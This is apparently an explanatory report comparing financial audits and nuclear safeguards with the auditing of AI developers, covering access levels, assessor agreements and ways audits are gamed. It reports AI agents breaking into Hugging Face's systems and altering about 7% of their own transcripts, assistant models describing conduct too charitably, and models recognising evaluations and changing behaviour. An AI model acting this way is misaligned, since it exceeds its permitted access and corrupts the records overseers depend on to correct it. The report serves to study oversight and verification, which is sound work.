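In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts "except for" a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor declares that the accounts as a whole are wrong, while in a disclaimer the auditor gives no opinion. The standard separates disclaimers from adverse opinions because missing records do not prove that the accounts are wrong.

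The auditor can also give a split opinion, so that one missing figure doesn't invalidate what the auditor did establish. In the warehouse example, the auditor counted the closing stock and could approve the figure of 400 crates at 31 December, but qualify the opinion on the year's profit, which depends on the unverified opening stock.

ISA 705 treats a client's refusal differently from an accident such as a fire. If managers limit the audit after the auditor has accepted the work, the auditor must ask them to remove the limit. If they refuse, the auditor must raise the matter with the board and look for other evidence. If the auditor can't get enough evidence and the possible effect is pervasive, the auditor must resign if that is practicable and the law allows it, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. A refusal may also lead the auditor to reassess the risk of fraud, but in the opinion the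 auditor still reports only the lack of evidence.

The company's managers must supply the records, and the auditor must try alternatives if they don't. Any penalty comes from the people who rely on the opinion. A bank may refuse a loan, for example, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission does not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor qualified the opinion because of a scope limitation. This system works because companies need the auditor's approval, so a disclaimer puts little pressure on an audited party that can do without it.

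### "Not able to verify" in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards agreements allow a finding that is stronger than an auditor's disclaimer but weaker than an accusation. Under Article 19 of the standard agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors may find that the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board does not have to show that any material is missing. If it had to wait for proof of diversion, a state that kept inspectors out could finish a bomb before the Board could act.

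After making this finding, the Board may report the state to the UN Security Council and may take other steps, such as cutting off technical assistance. Before it acts, it must consider how much assurance the existing inspections provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to supply any reassurance the Board needs. The agency therefore has to show what it tried to verify and why it failed, and the state then has to make verification possible.

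The Board made this finding about North Korea in April 1993, after the country refused to open the two suspected waste sites, and about Iran on 12 June 2025. In both cases it also made a separate finding of non-compliance. The Iranian resolution, as quoted by the IAEA, puts the two findings in separate paragraphs.

The distinction matters legally because the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, whereas Article 19 only permits it to report an inability to verify. Keeping the two findings separate also helps inspectors avoid a claim they might not be able to defend. A state can break its duty to cooperate without having diverted anything, and may be unable to account for material scattered by a bomb even if it has cooperated fully.

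Article 19 does not set a penalty. It leaves the consequences to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. A company that withholds its prices from a trade authority knows roughly what duty to expect, but a state that obstructs inspectors may face nothing, sanctions, or war, depending largely on its allies. That uncertainty weakens the incentive to cooperate and leaves each government free to interpret "not able to verify" as it likes.

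### Wording the result

A verification body can reduce such misreading by sorting each claim in a declaration into one of four outcomes. Here they are for the warehouse, where the records show 1,000 crates coming in and 900 going out.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Sufficient evidence agrees with the claim, within a stated margin of error | "We counted 400 crates on 31 December, as declared." |
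| Contradicted | Reliable evidence is incompatible with the claim | "The manager declared an opening stock of 300. An insurer's count that day found 450." |
| Not verified | Evidence exists, or may exist, but the verification body has not obtained it | "The manager refused to show us the January ledger, so we could not check the opening stock." |
| Not verifiable | No evidence that anyone can now obtain would settle the claim | "A fire destroyed every record of the opening stock. Rent bills suggest between 280 and 520 crates." |

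A single verdict on the whole declaration would leave out most of this. In the last example, the auditor can still report that, if the delivery records are right, at most 220 crates are missing.

A finding of "confirmed" needs a date and a scope. Counting the crates in one warehouse on 31 December doesn't confirm how many were in a second warehouse, or in the first one in March. "Contradicted" should apply only to the specific claim that the evidence rules out, such as North Korea's claim of 90 grams of plutonium. A false figure may be a mistake, so a finding of intent needs separate evidence, such as the back-dated disks in the Moscow laboratory.

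For an unverified claim, the report should state what the verification body asked for, when it asked, how the party answered and what would settle the matter. The IAEA states what would settle the matter when it writes that it can give no credible assurance about undeclared material in Iran "unless and until" Iran applies the Additional Protocol. The reader then knows that the gap could close and that the decision is Iran's.

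The label "not verifiable" is more dangerous because it can reward a party for destroying evidence. Iraq made parts of its account impossible to check by secretly destroying weapons. The report should therefore state the cause separately from the outcome, so that readers can distinguish accidental loss from deliberate destruction. It should also list the alternatives that the verification body tried. The label may not be permanent, since a new government can open the archives, as Syria's did after 2024.

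UNMOVIC could have used all four labels in March 2003. Physical remains and supplier records confirmed nearly all of the Scud missile account. Iraq's later admissions contradicted its early denial of a biological weapons programme. The 6,500 chemical bombs were not verified, but more air force records or interviews might have explained them. The exact quantity of anthrax Iraq had poured away was probably not verifiable, because soil tests could show that anthrax had been there but could hardly show how much.

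None of those labels means "Iraq has hidden weapons" or "Iraq has disarmed". According to Koch and colleagues, the last head of UNSCOM stressed Iraq's non-compliance in his summaries, Blix did so to a lesser degree, and the head of the IAEA stressed compliance. Part of the difference may reflect Iraq's greater openness about its nuclear work, but a reader could not easily tell how much came from the evidence and how much from what each head chose to emphasise.

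A decision-maker may still need to know how suspicious a gap is. The verification body can estimate this in a separate assessment that states its assumptions, such as the share of compliant parties that would also refuse. In the earlier example, a reader who thinks that share is 30% instead of 5% can then change the estimate from 82% to 43%. This doesn't change the finding that the party refused and the claim is not verified.

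## Establishing what an AI auditor needs and what developers have shown

AI developers also make declarations. A company may report publicly that its new model refuses to help anyone build a weapon, or tell a regulator that its staff have used an unreleased model without incident. A model is the program behind a product such as ChatGPT. To train one, the developer has computers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program does well on examples and practice tasks. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Its staff often use a model for their own work before the public can.

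Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that most outside assessments of AI rely on publicly available information and products. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer has declared.

### Four claims and the baselines they need

The easiest claim to check is that a released model refuses certain requests, such as for help making a poison. An auditor needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to see what goes into the model and what comes out. Suppose the auditor sends 300 varied requests and the model refuses them all. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would refuse 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%), so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the model complies with fewer than 1% of them.

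That may not be low enough. If users send a million such requests and the model complies with 0.5% of them, it gives 5,000 dangerous answers. The test also covers only the kinds of request the auditor thought of, and only the model as it was that week. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers change their systems so often that a conclusion can become misleading within days. But the auditor can run the test again, so a missing record does little harm.

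A claim that safeguards reduce a capability is harder to check because it compares the model with and without them. Suppose a developer says its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An auditor gives the released model 100 hacking tasks, and it completes three. If the same model completes 60 without its safeguards, the safeguards prevented 95% of the successes. If it completes four, the model was already bad at hacking, and the safeguards may have done nothing.

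The auditor therefore needs the model without its safeguards, which the developer has good reason not to release. The protected and unprotected versions must be otherwise identical. A developer could make its safeguards look better by supplying a more capable model for the comparison, so the auditor has to know where the unprotected model came from, just as an inspector has to know where a reference warhead came from.

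A developer may also declare that its models caused no incidents in internal use. To check this, the auditor needs a complete log of what the models did. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, the auditor has to read about 30,000 randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The developer's list of incidents is a poor substitute, because it contains only those that its staff or automatic monitors detected.

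The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 and said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". An outsider would need OpenAI's logs and Bonta's definition to confirm or dispute that figure.

The fourth claim is that training stayed under a limit, for example a cap on the amount of computation. The total is

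computation = chips × operations per second × seconds × share of capacity used

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the developer says it ran 20,000 chips for 100 days. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the developer used 40% of that capacity, the total is about 7 × 10²⁵, which is under the limit. If training really lasted 150 days, the total is just over it. The auditor cannot reliably tell from the finished model how long training lasted, so it needs the training records.

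Training may also start from an earlier model. If the developer had already used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train that model, and those operations count toward the limit, the 100-day run would also exceed it. The earlier model is the opening stock in this balance. An outsider might estimate the size of the developer's data centres, but the same chips also serve customers and run experiments, and only the developer's records show how it divided their time.

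| Claim | Baseline | Can an outsider obtain it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The released model refuses certain requests | A new measurement | Yes |
| Safeguards reduce a capability | The same model without safeguards | No |
| No incident occurred in internal use | A complete log of internal use | No |
| Training stayed under a limit | Training and computing records, including those for earlier models | No |

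### Other advantages the developer has

An auditor who obtained every record on the list above would still be at a disadvantage to the developer. Economists call this kind of gap an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows things the other needs.

An outside auditor may not know what to ask for. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and an auditor who hasn't heard of a model can't request its logs. Staff also know things that the files may not show, such as how they assembled a data set or which tests they tried and dropped. Readers of a published test result often can't tell what conditions the developer tested under, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

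The developer usually also controls the terms of the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees, and can strongly influence when the audit happens, what it covers and what the auditor publishes. A developer with that influence can steer an honest auditor towards favourable results, like the factory that picks three of its twelve monthly readings.

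The developer may also lack some of the information the auditor wants. Its staff may not have noticed an incident, or may not have had time to read the logs. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 ran into nearly all of these problems.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their access in unusual detail.

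The investigators were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. METR took no payment, but OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free to analyse the data. They valued this use at about $400,000.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

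OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because that was when the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place, which matched Hugging Face's account and the records the investigators saw. The investigators could not check its reason for the start date because that was outside the agreed scope. By OpenAI's own account, related activity had begun in May, and a compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The period suits a report on the attack on Hugging Face, but readers can't tell from it whether the attack was isolated.

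The main evidence was transcripts of each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for known signs of the intrusion. Such a search can easily miss agents that did something nobody had thought to look for. In their second report to OpenAI, the investigators pointed out gaps. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used one communication channel, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The two sets overlapped, and the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in total.

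The investigators could then test whether their set of transcripts was complete, because OpenAI had also given them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on the channel. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the channel. They had a record of only a little over 90% of that activity, because most transcripts had small gaps.

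Nuclear inspectors check drums on the floor against the ledger in the same way. If 5% of the messages had come from agents missing from the set, a sample of 100 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of those messages. The test was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but OpenAI would have had to remove an agent from both to hide it.

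Agents had altered at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so these did not show everything the agents had done. The alterations investigators found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more skilful ones. An AI system's log can therefore be false even when the developer hands over an unaltered copy, a problem that arms inspectors do not have to consider. The auditor has to ask whether the system could write to its own log, as well as whether the developer edited it.

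The investigators could not run the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This precaution was sensible, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the agents' actions under different conditions. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, which OpenAI supplied several times, and they questioned nine of its researchers.

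The three investigators had the transcripts but could not read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to describe an agent's conduct too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this reliance on AI as a reason to consider the study incomplete. The criticism is fair, and Wijk and colleagues make it themselves, but without the assistants they could have covered only a small part of the evidence.

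OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to quote thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report. They could also state whether a redaction mattered. The published report begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted, so readers can tell whether a redaction removed a finding or only a detail.

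Wijk and colleagues also admit that a pressure outside any contract influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They knew that a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions. An unpaid investigator who depends on future invitations still has an incentive to please the developer, though a weaker one than Gujarat's auditors had to please the plants that paid them.

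A separate review at about the same time gave outsiders deeper access to OpenAI but less freedom to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes the terms. The researchers could consult internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public received a broad summary, and this time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed these in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

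### From pledges to signed agreements

Developers had used outside testers before 2026. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, its 2023 model. Such testers can measure a model's capabilities before its public release, but they can't learn about incidents inside the company from a checkpoint alone. An embedded assessor, who works inside the developer under an agreed scope, could in principle also see the company's records.

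In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to give independent embedded evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic made its arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, while OpenAI turned to four specialist AI research organisations.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives the developer time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but there is little reason to delay a finding that a past claim was false. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super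 Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The agreements cover widely different subjects. In the table, "alignment" means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and reinforcement learning is training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

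| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, behaviour they have flagged, and some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
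| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. It will use white-box access, so it can examine the values inside a model as well as its answers. But OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for the results, although Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, and relays a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it counts for less as an independent check.

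Apollo's subject comes closest to the hard claims in the first table. Its team of six will spend four months testing four statements:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The third statement is that no incident occurred, so Apollo needs a complete log of internal use to confirm it. If Apollo saw only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, it could check how OpenAI had judged those cases, but not what the monitors had missed. A random sample of unflagged sessions would help much more. The fourth statement matters for the third, because if the monitors can't detect an attempt, a lack of flags is weak evidence that none took place.

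METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The assessment covers only that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. The two have also agreed in principle on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

None of the four projects covers computing limits, and thezvi notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

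### The terms in the Transluce agreement

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of how such an agreement works. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as the models' unedited written reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends.

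Transluce may ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is effectively a scope limitation. Publishing refusals puts at least some pressure on OpenAI and gives readers a better idea of which claims the assessors could not verify. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

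OpenAI may request redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. A more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. Anyone can test a released model to some extent, so the public most needs an assessor's findings on models it can't access. The committee will receive the full report, so OpenAI's board will know about any problems found in internal models, but outsiders will have to trust the board to act on them.

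Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

### What employees tell an assessor

Employees are often the best source of information missing from the records. They can tell an assessor which log is unreliable, or that a widely cited test is no longer informative. Developers and assessors therefore both care about who may speak to assessors and how assessors may use the answers.

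Apollo's agreement deals with this through an attestation rule, which thezvi quotes. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in August. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. Without them, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the statement, which would then be OpenAI's own declaration. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that Apollo could not settle some point about monitoring, but may not learn what the engineer said.

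The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a company can reasonably object to a public report based on informal remarks. It also gives Apollo a reason to look for records, which are better evidence than memory. But it works poorly for matters that nobody wrote down, such as a manager telling staff to ignore a warning. The employee's account may then be the only evidence, and the company under assessment decides whether it counts. Readers also can't infer much from a refusal to attest, because OpenAI might refuse whether the remark was false, true but confidential, or true but embarrassing.

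OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If someone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be brought in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps assessors reach an expert they can name, but an employee can't quietly report a problem if the company must hear of it first.

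OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The public record does not establish whether the firings were justified, but even if they were, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. A clear written rule on what staff may disclose would protect them better than a list of approved names.

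All three former employees criticise the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three know the company from inside but also have a grievance against it. The published terms independently support their main point.

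### How much access counts as "employee-like"

Altman used the phrase "employee-like access" in September, and much of the dispute is about whether OpenAI has provided it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told public radio that the assessments are very narrow in scope, that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, and argues that an investigation is not independent if its subject has the final say over so much of it.

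OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says assessors will use some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers have. The company's post says that, depending on the project, an assessor may receive items such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than a tester with an early checkpoint gets.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because the assessors have detailed access to a few areas. This kind of access is good for checking correctness. If OpenAI claims that its alignment tests cover deception, Transluce can read the tests and find out. The access is much less useful for checking completeness, because OpenAI chose the areas.

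METR offered a more precise standard in October. As Mother Jones quotes it, assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". On this reading, an assessor who studies monitoring should see what OpenAI's monitoring team sees, which probably includes at least some of the internal messages. Employee-like access would still have limits, since companies restrict their own staff as well.

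OpenAI gives three reasons for holding back: security, confidentiality and the lack of agreed standards. The security reason is strong for some terms. An assessor who learns how to evade a monitoring system knows something an attacker would pay for, which justifies escorts, background checks and devices that stay in the building. These precautions control what assessors can take out of the building, and OpenAI can apply them without limiting what assessors may look at inside.

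Trade secrets are a reason to limit what assessors see. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off" periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose similar cool-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors, and suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarise information too sensitive even for that, though the errors in the July investigation show that somebody would have to check the summary.

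A company can have good commercial reasons to hide how it trains a model, but those reasons rarely apply to how many incidents it has had. OpenAI could defend its restrictions more convincingly by explaining what secret each one protects.

The argument from missing standards is weaker. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, which is largely true. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, May 2026) was meant to inform standards that were still emerging. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but disclosing those conditions doesn't settle what they should be. The lack of a standard explains why the four agreements differ, but not why they fall short of a level of access that Altman had already named.

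The November disclosure terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions, and Apollo says that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Nathan Calvin, another critic of the narrow scope, still considers the collaborations a reasonable first step. thezvi takes a similar view and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. The weakness of this voluntary arrangement is that a developer with no legal duty to continue it can end it after an unwelcome report.

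### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much an outside audit of a developer could have found. The levels apply to "frontier" systems, meaning the most capable ones and those no more than a year behind. The proposal has dozens of contributors, including staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, though not all of them endorse every part of it.

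The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. Access should increase with the level and scope of the audit, and may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocated its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor relies on and can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI | Relies heavily on information from the developer and reports mainly on a particular system |
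| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Has more non-public information, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems and processes |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Can rule out deception by the developer on any matter of substance |

The scale is useful because it separates the quality of an auditor's work from the confidence it can justify. An excellent AAL-1 audit still depends on what the developer chose to supply. An auditor could check the first of the four claims at the start of this section at AAL-1, and probably the second if the developer provided the unprotected model. Checking that no incident occurred, or that training stayed under a limit, requires company-wide records and therefore at least AAL-2. Even then, a developer could keep a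 second set of logs or train a model on undisclosed computers, and only an AAL-4 audit is supposed to rule that out.

OpenAI's November agreements are probably best described as deep AAL-1 audits with some elements of AAL-2. The assessors will receive more internal information than most earlier testers, which is a feature of AAL-2. But each examines a selected run, set of tests or group of models, and none assesses the company as a whole.

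The same caution applies to the July investigation. Wijk and colleagues tested whether their transcripts were complete instead of accepting OpenAI's selection, which is the kind of work a higher level requires. They could do this because the agents' messages provided a second record. Auditors have no second record for most questions about a developer. Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilot projects to make the two upper levels possible. Some of that research measures how much more auditors find with deeper access, and some looks for ways to check a developer's records without trusting the developer.

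## Testing an AI system without relying on the developer's account

An auditor who can't trust a developer's old test results can sometimes produce new ones. A trained model is a file of numbers, and an exact copy behaves like the original under the same conditions. Most models generate text partly at random, so a single answer may not repeat, but each kind of answer should appear about as often. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 30 of 1,000 attempts, a second auditor with the same copy should usually get between about 15 and 45 in another 1,000. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could not rerun North Korea's 1989 plutonium separation, so they had to infer it from dust and waste.

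A new test measures how a model tends to behave, but it doesn't establish what the model did during a past incident. The incident may have depended on the instructions, software tools and other agents around the model, which the auditor would have to recreate. The developer must also have kept a copy of the model and be willing to let the auditor use it. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not test the main model involved because OpenAI had locked it away.

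### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes which tests an auditor can run with each kind of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's questions | Standard test questions and attempts to provoke harmful answers |
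| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| De facto white-box | Any operation on the model except copying it | Examining internal values, tracing how an answer arises, and training the model further |
| White-box | The model file itself | The same tests, on a copy the auditor holds |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results | Checks on how the developer built and tested the model |

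A developer that fears theft can offer de facto white-box access, which allows all of the tests without giving the auditor a copy of the model. But the auditor then has to trust that the developer's computers are running the correct model, a serious drawback for an auditor who suspects deception.

With only black-box access, an auditor can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a refusal might come from either. Rare failures are also hard to find, because nobody can try every question. In 2021 Google argued to the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Whether outputs are enough depends on what the auditor is trying to measure.

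### How a new test can mislead

A developer could send the auditor's questions to one model and the public's to another. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor with only one interface cannot detect this substitution in a fairness audit if the substituted answers meet the fairness threshold. The audit then establishes only "the compliance of the interface, not the platform".

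In practice, audited systems have differed from the real ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two cases involving Meta, Facebook's owner. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data that Meta had shared with them. In the other, critics pointed out that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently during a study than before it. These discrepancies don't prove intent, but either one could mislead an auditor.

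The auditor can compare answers from the official interface with answers from a second route, such as an ordinary customer account. If the two routes lead to models that disagree on 5% of questions, putting 60 questions to both gives about a 95% chance of at least one disagreement (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). With a language model, the auditor must also allow for random variation between answers. The method fails for a model that only the developer's staff use, because there is no customer account. The auditor would then need technical proof of which model ran.

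Even the right model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that advanced models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. An honest developer may not know this is happening. The auditor can make the test look more like ordinary use, ideally by replaying real sessions, but those sessions come from the developer's logs.

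Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that auditors should inspect a model's internals, because its outward behaviour varies with the setting in which people use it. They expect this inspection to reveal harmful capabilities whatever the setting. Experiments with it have had more mixed results.

An auditor may also have no unmodified version of the model for comparison. Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions in a biology test correctly. It may never have been able to do better, or the developer may have trained it to do worse. Tlaie and Farrell recommend testing a model before and after such a change, but this requires the developer to have saved the earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint is gone, the auditor can try to reverse the change with more training, but the resulting model may differ from the original.

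### Passing the audit while breaking the rule

A developer that recognises an auditor's questions can answer them as the rule requires and treat everyone else as before. The auditor's best defence is to learn some of the correct answers from another source and keep them private.

Suppose a rule requires a lender's model to approve the same share of applicants from two districts, north and south. The auditor submits 100 past applicants from each. The auditor also has a private file showing that 60 of the northern applicants and 40 of the southern applicants repaid, and which ones they were. The real model approves 60 northern and 40 southern applicants, so it breaks the rule by 20 percentage points. It makes 20 mistakes, because in each district it approves five people who did not repay and rejects five who did. Models make mistakes even when the lender is honest, so the auditor treats the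 answers as suspicious only if more than 30 are wrong.

| What the lender submits | North approved | South approved | Gap | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real model's answers | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 20 |
| 20 changed answers, without knowing the file | 50 | 50 | None | About 37 |
| 10 changed answers, without knowing the file | 55 | 45 | 10 points | At most 30 |
| Answers chosen with the file | 50 | 50 | None | 20 |

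To close the gap, the lender has to reject ten more northern applicants and approve ten more southern ones. It doesn't know who repaid, so most of the changes turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it chooses the applicants at random, the auditor catches it about 99% of the time. It can safely change ten answers, which hides half the gap. It could probably hide more by changing the answers where its model's predictions are least certain.

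If the lender obtains the file, it can approve 50 northern applicants who repaid, all 40 southern applicants who repaid and ten other southern applicants. This removes the gap and produces 20 mistakes, the same number as the real model makes. The model then looks fair and plausible to the auditor, even though the public still faces a 20-point gap.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a developer who knows which sets of answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose one that is also fair. The proof assumes only that at least one plausible set is fair, since otherwise the auditor could condemn the developer without an audit. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is therefore easy to fool. In their mathematical model, even a private dataset gives no protection if the correct answers in it happen to be perfectly fair, because the developer can then make its own answers fairer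 without moving them further from the correct ones.

They also tested the idea on photographs of celebrities and US census records. To simulate a cheating developer, they used standard methods for making a model fairer, but applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. These methods could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then set a limit on mistakes, based on the most accurate models they had trained, and raised the number of audit questions from 100 to 5,000. The gap a developer could hide within that limit fell to zero in only one of the four cases, deciding whether a face was smiling. That task is easy, so an honest developer's model makes few mistakes and the auditor can set a strict limit. In harder tasks, a cheating developer can pass off its changes as ordinary errors.

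These results describe a worst case, in which the developer receives all the questions at once and knows they come from the auditor. An auditor who asks them one at a time from ordinary accounts is harder to recognise. But the developer still sees the questions in every audit, and if it stores them, it might work out the correct answers before the next audit. The auditor would therefore be wise to collect new cases each time.

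An auditor can also hold the developer to the answers it has already given. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) studies audits in which a lender that has rejected an applicant must give the same answer if the auditor asks again. From all the models that fit the answers so far, the auditor works out how far the true approval gap could be from the measured one, then chooses further questions to narrow that range. This helps if the auditor knows that the developer uses a simple kind of model, because a few answers then determine many others. If the model is flexible enough to give any combination of answers, the earlier answers constrain it only on the questions the auditor has already asked.

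### How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

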